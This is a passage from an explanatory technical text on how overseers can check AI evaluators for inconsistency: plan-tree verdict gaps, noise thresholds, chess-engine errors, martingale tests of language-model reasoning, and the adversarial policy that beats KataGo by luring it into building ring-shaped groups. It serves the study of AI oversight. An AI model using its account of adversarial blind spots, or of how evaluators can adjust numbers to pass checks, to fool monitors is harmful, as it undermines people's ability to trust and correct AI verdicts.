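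The result depends heavily on the assumed noise. Paleka and colleagues model a forecaster that runs 400 simulations of the world and reports how often the event occurs. The standard deviation of its forecast is 0.05 × √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.025 for a forecast of 0.5 and about 0.011 for one of 0.95. They count a violation when the gap exceeds 2.58 standard deviations. Under this model, the hospital's gap is a clear violation, at more than four standard deviations from zero. If every answer, including the branch probability, has a standard deviation of 0.05 instead, the gap is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero. Paleka and colleagues say that their noise model sets how strict the test is and doesn't estimate any real forecaster's noise. An overseer can measure the noise by asking a sample of questions 20 or 30 times each and looking at the spread of the answers to each question.

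Fluri and colleagues asked their language models each question three or six times and took the median. The median is safer than the average when a model occasionally misreads a question and gives the probability of the opposite event, because one such answer barely moves it. But the median is a little less precise. With nine answers and normally distributed noise, it varies about 20% more than the average does.

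Fluri and colleagues also argue that when the stakes are high, it is fair to count random variation as inconsistency. If the hospital will act on a single answer, averaging nine answers makes the evaluator look more consistent than it will be in use, so the overseer should record the spread of the answers as well as the gap.

### False alarms across a large tree

A gap of more than two standard deviations occurs by chance about 4.5% of the time. That may be acceptable for one node, but in a tree with 1,000 parents it means about 45 false alarms even if the evaluator's average verdicts are perfectly consistent. Averaging more answers doesn't change the false alarm rate if the threshold stays at two standard deviations, because the threshold shrinks along with the noise, but it does help the check catch more real gaps. The table assumes two equally likely children and a standard deviation of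 0.05 per verdict. Its last two columns give the chance of flagging a node whose real gap is 0.10.

| Threshold in standard deviations | Expected false alarms among 1,000 parents | Flagged with one verdict per node | Flagged with nine verdicts per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 36% | over 99% |
| 2.58 | 10 | 17% | 99% |
| 3.29 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4.06 | 0.05 | under 1% | 80% |

With single verdicts, in every row the overseer either gets dozens of false alarms or misses nearly all the real gaps. With nine verdicts, a threshold of about 3.3 gives one false alarm and still catches most real gaps of this size.

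A tree with 1,000 parents and two children for each has 2,001 nodes, so collecting nine verdicts on each node takes about 18,000 calls. The overseer can use fewer calls by asking once about every node, then collecting nine new verdicts on each parent and its children where the gap exceeds two standard deviations. If the evaluator is consistent, this takes about 3,200 calls, and only about two of the 45 false alarms survive the second test. The second average must exclude the first answers, because the overseer picked those nodes for their extreme first answers. However, the 64% of real gaps missed in the first pass are never rechecked. Lowering the first threshold to one standard deviation reduces that share to about 26% but raises the total to roughly 10,500 calls.

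### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Repeating the questions removes only errors that vary between answers. If something in the parent question makes the evaluator answer 0.06 too low every time, the average of 900 answers is still 0.06 too low. With enough repeats, the random noise becomes small enough for this shift to show up as a violation at every node.

A shift in the verdicts changes the gap between a parent and the average of its children only if it affects the two differently. Adding 0.05 to every verdict in the hospital's tree raises both by 0.05, so the gap stays the same.

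Rounding, for example, can make verdicts inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%, and estimated that this alone could cause inconsistencies of up to 0.05. In a plan tree, rounding may move the parent by up to 0.025 in one direction and the average of the children by up to 0.025 in the other. The resulting gap of up to 0.05 can exceed the 0.041 that counts as two standard deviations after nine repeats. The overseer can ask for finer figures, or add 0.05 to the threshold if the evaluator still rounds.

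Wording has a larger effect than random variation between repeats. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question in four different phrasings and found that the answers differed by more than 0.2 for about 30% of the questions. When they repeated the same question four times word for word, this happened for only 6%. It is therefore better to ask the evaluator a question in nine phrasings than to repeat one phrasing nine times. Averaging over the phrasings can reduce the effect of wording, while repeats would only give a precise estimate of the evaluator's answer to one arbitrary phrasing.

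### Longer stretches of a plan draw more rejections

A question about a whole plan covers more future steps than a question about a situation halfway through it, and this difference alone can shift verdicts. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, measured the effect in language models that approve or reject an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. They took correct plans from two test environments, a retail customer-service system and a collection of simulated apps called AppWorld. In each plan, they replaced one action with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as exchanging an item for a version the customer hadn't requested. The reviewing model saw a stretch of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions ending with the wrong one. In a separate call, it saw the same stretch with the correct action restored.

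Testing each wrong stretch against a correct twin matters because a reviewer that rejects everything catches every error. Han and colleagues therefore subtract the share of correct stretches that a reviewer rejects from the share of wrong ones that it rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that can't tell them apart. These are the retail results for two of the six models:

| Actions reviewed | Llama-3.3-70B: wrong / correct stretches rejected | Difference | Claude Opus 4.8: wrong / correct stretches rejected | Difference |
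|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% / 42% | 0.35 | 99% / 3% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 80% / 19% | 0.60 | 100% / 19% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 90% / 55% | 0.35 | 100% / 32% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 92% / 81% | 0.11 | 100% / 74% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97% / 94% | 0.04 | 100% / 100% | 0.00 |

All six models did best with one or two actions in both environments. With eight actions, five of the six rejected every correct retail stretch, but there were only 31 of these, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In AppWorld, which had 200 correct stretches, the share rejected rose less, from 31% to about 70% for Claude Opus 4.8.

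The main cause seems to be missing information. None of the actions in a stretch had been carried out, so the reviewer couldn't see the results of earlier look-ups that later actions depended on. Han and colleagues had told the reviewers not to treat a missing result as an error, but they did so more often as the stretches got longer. When Llama received the missing results, it rejected 29% of the correct eight-action stretches instead of 94%. Adding meaningless text of similar length made no difference. In AppWorld, the missing results explained only 38% of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

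Han and colleagues didn't compare verdicts on parent and child nodes, but an evaluator with this habit would probably rate a whole plan too low compared with the situations that follow from it. The tree would then show negative gaps nearly everywhere. These gaps would be real inconsistencies, but the hospital would learn nothing from them about its own plan.

The overseer can detect such a shift by comparing many gaps. If the average gap across 200 parents at the same depth is −0.06, a parent at −0.07 is unremarkable and one at +0.10 stands out. Subtracting the average works only if the shift is about the same for every plan, which it wasn't in the retail tests. Han and colleagues also asked the reviewers for a probability of error, and these probabilities separated wrong plans from correct ones less well with eight actions than with two. No fixed correction can restore that lost separation.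 It is better to make the questions alike by describing all the remaining steps in both questions and changing only the assumption, such as "the trial copy is clean".

### Finding the wrong verdict

Suppose the hospital's gap of 0.10 survives nine new verdicts in varied wording. Then at least one verdict is wrong, or the branch probability is wrong if the evaluator supplied it. Arithmetic can sometimes narrow down the possibilities. The evaluator gave 0.90 to the plan, 0.95 to the clean branch and 0.20 to the corrupted one, and the records show that 80% of trial copies come out clean. If only the plan's verdict is wrong, it should be 0.80. If only the corrupted branch's verdict is wrong, it should be 0.70. The clean branch's verdict can't be the only error, because it would have to be 1.075. It makes sense to check the corrupted branch first, because an error of 0.50 there would be easier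 to find than an error of 0.10 in the plan's verdict.

The next step is to extend the tree below that branch. Suppose the evaluator gives 0.70 to repairing the entries and 0.60 to starting again from a backup. The corrupted branch should then be worth 0.70 by the choice rule, so its verdict of 0.20 has a gap of −0.50. The gaps at this node and its parent now have opposite signs, which is the pattern a single wrong verdict leaves. If a verdict is too low by some amount, the gap at its own node is negative by that amount, and the gap at its parent is positive by that amount times the branch probability, here 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10.

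Comparing verdicts at different depths gives the same answer. The children's verdicts imply 0.80 for the plan. If the nodes below the clean branch support its 0.95, the verdicts two levels down imply 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which matches the verdict on the plan, so only the middle level disagrees. If the evaluator had instead given the two options 0.20 and 0.15, its low verdict on the corrupted branch would stand, and the plan's 0.90 would become the suspect verdict.

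Asking again with more detail can show why a verdict is wrong. If the verdict on the corrupted branch rises from 0.20 to 0.70 once the question mentions the backup, the evaluator was missing a fact, and the hospital should add it to every call. The overseer can also show the evaluator its conflicting verdicts and ask it to explain them. The explanation may be useful, but if the evaluator revises its numbers so that they agree, it still hasn't passed the check, because it could see what they had to add up to. Adjusting the numbers by formula may not make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues tried replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones and saw no reliable gain in accuracy.

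All these methods use some of the evaluator's verdicts to judge others, and several verdicts can share the same mistake. If the evaluator wrongly believes that the backup is complete, it will overrate both options below the corrupted branch, and anyone relying on the deeper verdicts will misidentify the source of the error. At some stage, a person has to check the facts. By then the question is much narrower than the hospital's original one, and someone on its staff can find out whether last night's backup contains every record. Such checks at the frontier can also reveal errors that produce no gap.

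## Errors found in game-playing programs

Chess and Go programs play better than any human, so people can rarely tell by looking whether one of their verdicts is right. It is also easy to collect hundreds of thousands of verdicts from them. Fluri and colleagues made two parent-child comparisons on Leela Chess Zero, one for forced moves and one for the move Leela recommends. For each, they took 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. Leela searched 400 nodes, enough for superhuman play, to produce a verdict between −1 and 1. They made the move, had Leela search another 400 nodes from the new position, and compared the two verdicts after reversing the sign of the second.

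### Gaps before and after a chess move

The table gives the share of positions in which the gap was larger than each threshold.

| Move played | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%), its verdict changed by more than a quarter of the distance between a certain loss and a certain win. Random variation can't explain these gaps, because Leela was set to give practically the same verdict every time.

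In one of the positions, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to the square e8 (Re8) and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, it put that chance at 0%, because Re8 lets White force checkmate. Leela's verdict on a position is its verdict on the best move it has found, so the 68% was also its verdict on Re8, and for that move it was badly wrong. The 68% may still have been right for the original position, if Black had a better move.

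The likely cause is the way Leela divided its search. From the first position, it spread 400 nodes over all of Black's moves and White's replies, while from the second, all 400 went to the consequences of Re8. This may also be why forced moves produced fewer large gaps. When there is only one legal move, almost all the nodes in the first search already go to the position that follows.

Small gaps don't necessarily indicate a mistake of this kind. Chess involves no chance, so with perfect play every position is already a win, a draw or a loss, and playing the best move doesn't change that result. A verdict of 0.4 therefore means the program hasn't worked out the result, and by the end of the game the verdict has to become 1, 0 or −1. If the player goes on to win, it must rise by 0.6. Spread evenly over 60 remaining single moves, that is 0.01 per move, but over six moves it is 0.1. Fluri and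 colleagues allow for this drift with a margin of about 1/N when N moves remain. Their positions all came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces on the board, so most of the games probably had dozens of moves to go. The margin could account for some of the gaps just above 0.05, but for few of those above 0.25.

They also swapped the two sides' pieces, which gives the same game with the colours reversed. Leela's verdicts differed by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of these pairs, compared with 2.6% for recommended moves. Its verdicts are much more consistent between two versions of one position than between a position and its consequences, though some of that difference may come from the expected drift.

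### More search, harder positions and a second program

Leela becomes more consistent when it searches for longer, as the results for recommended moves show.

| Nodes searched | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

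With a single node, Leela doesn't look ahead, and a third of its verdicts change by more than 0.1. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the threshold. The decline is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. If that trend continued, reducing the share of gaps above 0.1 by another factor of 100 would take about 300 times as much search.

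These positions came from ordinary games. Fluri and colleagues ran their deliberate search for failures only on a symmetry check, in which they rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. The search found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. The evaluations of a board and its rotation differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of random boards and for 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards that the search produced. Differences above 0.05 were rarer in the search, appearing for about 9% of its boards compared with 15% of random boards. A low failure rate on typical positions is therefore weak evidence about positions chosen to cause failures.

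The researchers repeated the tests on Stockfish 15.1, another superhuman chess program, which could score positions with either a neural network or a formula written by experts. They set the search to 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the formula, so that each version played about as well as Leela. With the network, gaps above 0.1 appeared in 15.8% of the recommended-move tests and 7.3% of the forced-move tests. With the formula, the figures were 8.5% and 8.1%. These figures aren't comparable with Leela's because Stockfish gives a full 1 or −1 once a result is likely enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. This makes Stockfish's differences larger.

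The two versions of Stockfish are easier to compare with each other. When the formula version searched only 81,000 nodes, its figures rose to 13.5% and 15.4%. The network version would beat it in a large majority of games at that setting, but the two were about equally consistent on recommended moves. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the scoring. An overseer also can't infer an evaluator's consistency from its strength.

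### Estimates from different depths

A gap between a parent and its children is a disagreement between two depths of the tree. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compare more depths at once and use the disagreement to measure what a program doesn't know. Their method works for any program that has learned a value function, which is an evaluator, and a model of its environment, which predicts the next situation and the reward. The program can estimate the value of a situation s directly. It can also use the model to look k steps ahead, add up the predicted rewards and apply the value function only to the situation sₖ at the end:

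Uₖ(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏU(sₖ)]

When k = 0, the estimate is the direct verdict U(s). The difference between U₀ and U₁ is the consistency gap, computed with the model's predictions instead of known branch probabilities. Varying k from 0 to n gives n + 1 estimates of the same value, which Filos and colleagues call an *implicit value ensemble*. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, which requires several separately trained networks, it uses only what the program already has.

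If the model and the value function were both correct, they would give the same estimate at every depth, so a wide spread means at least one of them is wrong. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. For the hospital's plan, the direct verdict was 0.90, the situations one level down implied 0.80, and those two levels down implied 0.90, so the standard deviation is about 0.05. The spread should be small in familiar situations, because training has pulled each estimate towards what actually happened. It can be larger in unfamiliar situations, where training has not pulled the estimates together and they depend on the model and the value function in different ways.

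Filos and colleagues first tested this in a 25-cell gridworld, a simple simulated environment in which a program moves between the cells of a grid. They collected data from random movement and removed every step into the top left cell, so the program learned nothing about that cell. The spread was low in the cells the data covered and higher in the missing one. They then trained a program on five video games with randomly generated levels. The spread stayed low on levels it had trained on and was higher on new ones. Training on more levels reduced the spread on new levels and improved performance on them.

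A program can learn more by seeking out situations where its estimates have a high spread. In the gridworld, a program that did this reached the missing cell more often than one that moved at random. A harder test used a simulated walking robot whose rewards below a cut-off counted as zero, which made it hard to discover what works. With the cut-off at half the maximum reward, the standard program scored 80 out of 1,000. Acting on the average of the estimates raised this to 210, and adding a bonus for spread raised it to 330. A separately trained ensemble of value functions scored 280. Each method had only three runs, with standard errors of 50 to 70, so the last two scores are too close to show which method is better.

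For safety, the program should instead avoid situations with a high spread. Filos and colleagues tested this by making movement in the gridworld much more random and measuring how often the program ended up in the unfamiliar cell. They report that avoiding spread made the program robust to the change, though a grid of 25 cells is much simpler than a hospital database.

Averaging the estimates also helps in planning. In a small version of Breakout, a program that learned from the average of several depths scored 22.0, while one that used only the one-step estimate scored 13.8 and one that used only the five-step estimate scored 4.2. The average did clearly better in four of the five games tested and made no real difference in the fifth. The poor five-step scores show that checking a plan more deeply with a learned model doesn't necessarily give a better estimate.

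Low spread is weaker evidence than high spread, because a model and a value function can agree when both are wrong in matching ways. Filos and colleagues expect training on real data to prevent solutions that are "degenerate but self-consistent". But KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, had a serious error of this kind even though it learned from the real results of games.

### The rings that KataGo misjudged

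In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to build a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it.

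Wang and colleagues describe one such game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 74, the adversary began to surround KataGo's stones in the top left, and KataGo formed a ring there over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found. After that, it could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game.

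In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture, when the game has usually been lost for several moves. KataGo's last chance to win came on average 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 games at 1,600 visits per move, and 8.4 moves before it in another 25 games at 10 million visits.

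Wang and colleagues didn't run a consistency check, but their record of KataGo's estimates shows what one would have found. During those last few moves, KataGo rates both a position and the one that follows it at 0.99, when the correct rating for both is close to 0. The consistency gap is zero because the same error of almost 1 cancels in the subtraction. A large gap appears when the estimate collapses, but by then it's too late to save the ring. In some games the estimate swung up and down before settling, so a check would have given an earlier warning.

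The error lasted so long because the capture that would have exposed it was several moves away. An earlier adversary used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass when it would lose under the computer scoring rules if both players passed. Without search, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move in all 250 games tested, but won only three. The end of the game was just one move away, so comparing this estimate with the actual score would have shown a gap of almost 1 in the games it lost. The trick stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits.

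Judging rings correctly takes far more search. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits. Search only helps if it follows the line of play that leads to the capture, and a program that rates the ring as safe tends to spend few visits on that line.

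Comparing two nearly identical positions does expose the error. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. They chose the stone so that the best move and the player in the lead stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo rated the original and altered positions very differently. A tester could use such pairs as a consistency check, but would first have to suspect that rings matter and know enough about Go to be sure that the change shouldn't affect the rating.

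Checking with another Go program would not have reliably revealed the error either. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players have since used rings to beat several more.

### Attempts to remove the error

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 test games against a retrained KataGo using 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing rings.

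Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against a newly trained adversary.

| Defence | KataGo's or its replacement's visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, as KataGo's developers did up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo against an adversary, then the adversary against KataGo | 512 | 81% |
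| A new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries in the table all won with rings, though of different shapes and sizes. Humans find these differences slight and can defend against one shape about as easily as another. The retrained programs could handle the shapes they were trained on but not new ones. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the adversary in the middle row won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

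Because the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. A copy of KataGo shares its blind spot, so it would rarely exploit a ring. The results of such games would seldom contradict the verdict that the ring is safe, and training would leave the verdicts on parent and child equally wrong.

These programs have changed since the tests. The KataGo project reported in September 2026 that training with new transformer models was going well. The new models may be stronger, but the result for the vision transformer gives no reason to expect that changing the network alone will remove the error. Version 18 of Stockfish has a new network architecture, and its developers can now train its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, so the percentages for version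 15.1 may no longer hold. An overseer who uses Stockfish to check one of Leela's verdicts may also get a less independent answer, since Stockfish could have learned some of Leela's mistakes.

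## Inconsistency measured in language models

Most measurements of inconsistency in language models concern either forecasts of news events or shifts in a model's verdict as it reasons through a question in writing, and hardly any concern plans. In chess, the rules fix the position that follows a move, so a tester can compare a program's verdicts before and after it. When a language model reasons in writing, the next situation is whatever paragraph it writes, and its verdict may shift with each one.

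### The martingale property

Suppose the hospital's evaluator rates the plan at 0.90 on a first reading and is about to reason about it for several paragraphs. If it did this many times from the same start, it might end at 0.95 in four cases out of five and at 0.70 in the fifth. Those verdicts average 0.90, which matches the first one. If they averaged 0.80, the evaluator should have given 0.80 at the start, because its own further reasoning would take it there on average. Writing bₜ for the verdict after t steps of reasoning, the condition is

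E[bₜ₊₁ | bₜ] = bₜ

where the vertical bar means "given". Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. It may move a long way, but nobody can predict the direction from the present verdict.

This applies the chance-node rule to a line of reasoning. The parent is the reasoning so far, the children are the paragraphs the model might write next, and the branch probabilities are how often it would write each one. The overseer doesn't have to estimate those probabilities, because letting the model continue 50 times from the same point samples the branches according to them.

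The true chance that a partly written solution will end in a correct answer is always a martingale. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, prove that this also fixes how much the chance moves. If V is the chance at the start, then the squared changes along a solution, added up and averaged over many solutions, come to exactly

V(1 − V)

They use the property to smooth value estimates during training, but it could serve as a second test of an evaluator. If the hospital's plan truly has a 0.90 chance, the squared changes should total 0.09. If an evaluator's verdict moves by 0.10 at each of 20 steps, the total is 0.20, so the verdict swings too much even if the rises and falls cancel out. Random noise also raises the total. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each verdict adds about 0.005 per step, or 0.10 over 20 steps, so this test also needs averages of repeated verdicts.

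### Beliefs that strengthen themselves

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for one predictable kind of movement, in which a model's belief grows stronger because the model already leans that way. They fitted a straight line to the change in belief:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M, called the *Martingale Score*, should be zero if the martingale property holds. If M is 0.1 and two questions start with beliefs 0.50 apart, the higher belief will on average gain 0.05 more than the lower one in a single step.

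The study covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events from prediction sites, judged opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite arguments against their own views), and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. They reasoned either step by step in writing (chain of thought) or through a debate between two copies of the same model. Each model did each task with three system prompts, giving 54 set-ups for each way of reasoning.

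| Domain | Chain of thought: positive scores | Chain of thought: mean | Debate: positive scores | Debate: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| Value-laden questions | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.086 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The mean for paper review should be about 0.057 rather than 0.086, a figure that results only from counting the three negative scores as positive or leaving them out. All three negative scores came from a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, which should have raised the scores.

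Prompting the models to be open-minded and think critically barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. He et al. conclude from a regression over all the set-ups that debate reduces the effect. The published scores clearly support this for forecasting, but in paper review the scores are higher with debate. A turn in a debate may also cover more than a step in a chain of thought, so the mean scores for the two methods may not be comparable.

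A slope of this size would be hard to see at a single node of a plan tree. If a belief of 0.50 tends to stay where it is, a slope of 0.10 takes a verdict of 0.90 to 0.94 in one step, a consistency gap of −0.04. Noise alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 0.06 when the overseer has one verdict per node. A regression over hundreds of questions can still detect the pattern. The scores are also per step, so the effect can build up over a long chain.

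DeepSeek R1 strengthened its beliefs significantly less than the other five models. It was the only one of the six trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Most newer models have similar training, so they may score lower too.

### The link with accuracy

He et al. measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% for every event scores 0.25. Among the chain-of-thought forecasting set-ups, a Martingale Score of zero was associated with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 was associated with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

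Each data point in that comparison is a whole set-up, not a single forecast. Forecasts were less accurate in set-ups with more self-strengthening belief, but this doesn't show that removing the tendency would improve a given model's forecasts. A prompt that forbids counterarguments could both raise the Martingale Score and reduce accuracy, although the association also appeared in regressions that controlled for the prompt, the model and the domain.

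In their main results, He and colleagues report a positive correlation across all set-ups, but they list among the study's limitations that it does not demonstrate the correlation for paper review. They suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. The value-laden questions have no correct answers, so only the forecasting results support the link with accuracy.

### What the Martingale Score can miss or invent

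A model whose beliefs never change scores exactly zero, the ideal score, even though the arguments have no effect on it. A model that raises every belief by 0.05 at each step also scores zero, although its changes are entirely predictable. This is because the regression's constant term absorbs the rise, and the score uses only the slope. An overseer should therefore also check the average change in belief.

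Noise in the prior belief pushes the score down. If a prior happens to come out too high, the next belief will tend to be lower, which looks like a change of mind. Suppose that true prior beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions and that measurement noise has one of 0.05. A perfectly coherent model would then score

−0.05² / (0.25² + 0.05²) ≈ −0.04

That is as large as the average forecasting score but has the opposite sign. Noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores, which would probably have been higher without it.

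The way He and colleagues measured belief could instead have inflated the score. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning and give its own probability after each step, rather than asking the reasoning model for its probabilities. A positive score may therefore partly reflect how easily one-sided arguments sway GPT-4o. In one of the published prompts, GPT-4o also receives the whole chain at once and is told to base each probability only on the steps up to that point. If it doesn't fully manage this, the ending affects the early probabilities. If the true changes in belief had a standard deviation of 0.10 and each prior moved a fifth of the way towards the final belief, a coherent model would score about +0.025, two-thirds of the forecasting average.

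Three other models and two people largely agreed with GPT-4o. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for the people, who rated 20 and 18 problems respectively. But the people did the same task as the models, so their agreement doesn't rule out that seeing later steps influenced how every judge rated earlier ones. Rating each step in a separate call that shows the chain only up to that step would show whether this happened.

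### Drift in a model's own probabilities

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a model's consistency without using a judge. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a multiple-choice question and told it to write a long list of answers, each drawn at random from its own beliefs. Before each answer, they computed the exact probability that the model assigned to every option. The earlier answers contain no new information about the question, so the probabilities, averaged over many such lists, should stay the same throughout the list.

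The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove that the model has become one.

Even a true martingale can be uninformative here. For example, a model might pick A with probability 0.7 and then repeat its first answer forever. After one answer, its probability for A rises to 1 in 70% of lists and falls to 0 in the rest, so the average is still 0.7. The model passes perfectly whatever the right answer is.

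Kim and colleagues tried two ways to remove the early drift. First, they asked the question in the ordinary way up to five times, in separate calls, and put those answers into the prompt as "seeds" before the list began. Second, they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched the averages it would reach a few answers later. Both methods reduced the drift in Llama and in a second model, OLMo-3-7B, on 50 questions from three benchmarks. Fine-tuning reduced it more than seeding, and combining the two worked best.

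Accuracy hardly changed compared with asking the question once. These are Llama's results on the three benchmarks, which had 100, 200 and 200 questions.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| List of answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| List of answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 62.3% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
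| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

With so few questions, differences of about a point are not meaningful. The more important result is in the second row, where the model's probabilities also settled without seeds, but the most probable answers were right only 50% of the time, compared with 78% for the model's ordinary answers. This drop is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' description of the settled state as the model's true belief.

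Fine-tuning had an uneven effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average mismatch for ordinary questions was 0.25, 0.13 and 0.11 on the three benchmarks. Fine-tuning with five seeds lowered it to 0.16, 0.08 and 0.07. With one seed, it was 0.12, 0.19 and 0.11, so calibration improved only on the first benchmark. Kim and colleagues say the method stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness".

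### Inconsistent forecasts as losing bets

Forecasting questions allow a closer comparison with plan trees, because a tester can ask for every verdict separately and check the answers against events. Paleka and colleagues' *arbitrage measure* of inconsistency is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee if a forecaster had to offer its probabilities as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If the forecasts contradict one another, the trader can choose new prices that earn a profit whatever happens.

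Take a forced step with verdicts of 0.70 for the parent and 0.40 for the child. The trader moves both to 0.555. If the plan succeeds, the trader loses 0.232 on the parent and gains 0.327 on the child. If it fails, the trader gains 0.394 on the parent and loses 0.299 on the child. The profit is 0.095 either way. For two verdicts a and b that should be equal, the general formula is

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

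This measure scores equal gaps between probabilities differently depending on where they lie. A gap of 0.10 scores 0.010 between 0.50 and 0.60, 0.020 between 0.80 and 0.90, and 0.057 between 0.89 and 0.99. The higher score near 1 suits plans whose failure would be serious, because the gap between 0.89 and 0.99 is the difference between an 11% and a 1% chance of failure. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a violation.

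They tested forecasters built on eight language models, most of them on 5,000 groups of related questions. Some questions came from prediction sites, and a model wrote the others based on news articles. For each rule, they compared the forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The last column gives the share of violations for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on the two sets of questions.

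| Rule | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news questions | Violations by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two conditional chances | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% and 66% |
| Product of three conditional chances | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% and 54% |
| Same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% and 53% |
| Chance node with two branches | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% and 45% |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | not reported |

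The product rules, which apply to steps that must all succeed, predicted accuracy well. They predicted it better than MMLU, a general knowledge test whose error rate had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The chance-node rule barely predicted it, possibly because a forecaster can pass the rule by ignoring the condition.

The low figure also depends on how one scores the gaps. When Paleka and colleagues measured them in standard deviations of noise instead of betting profit, the chance node's correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.77 on the prediction-site questions but was still only 0.06 on the news questions. With so few forecasters, one or two unusual ones can change a correlation greatly. Paleka and colleagues add that better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if consistency did not affect accuracy.

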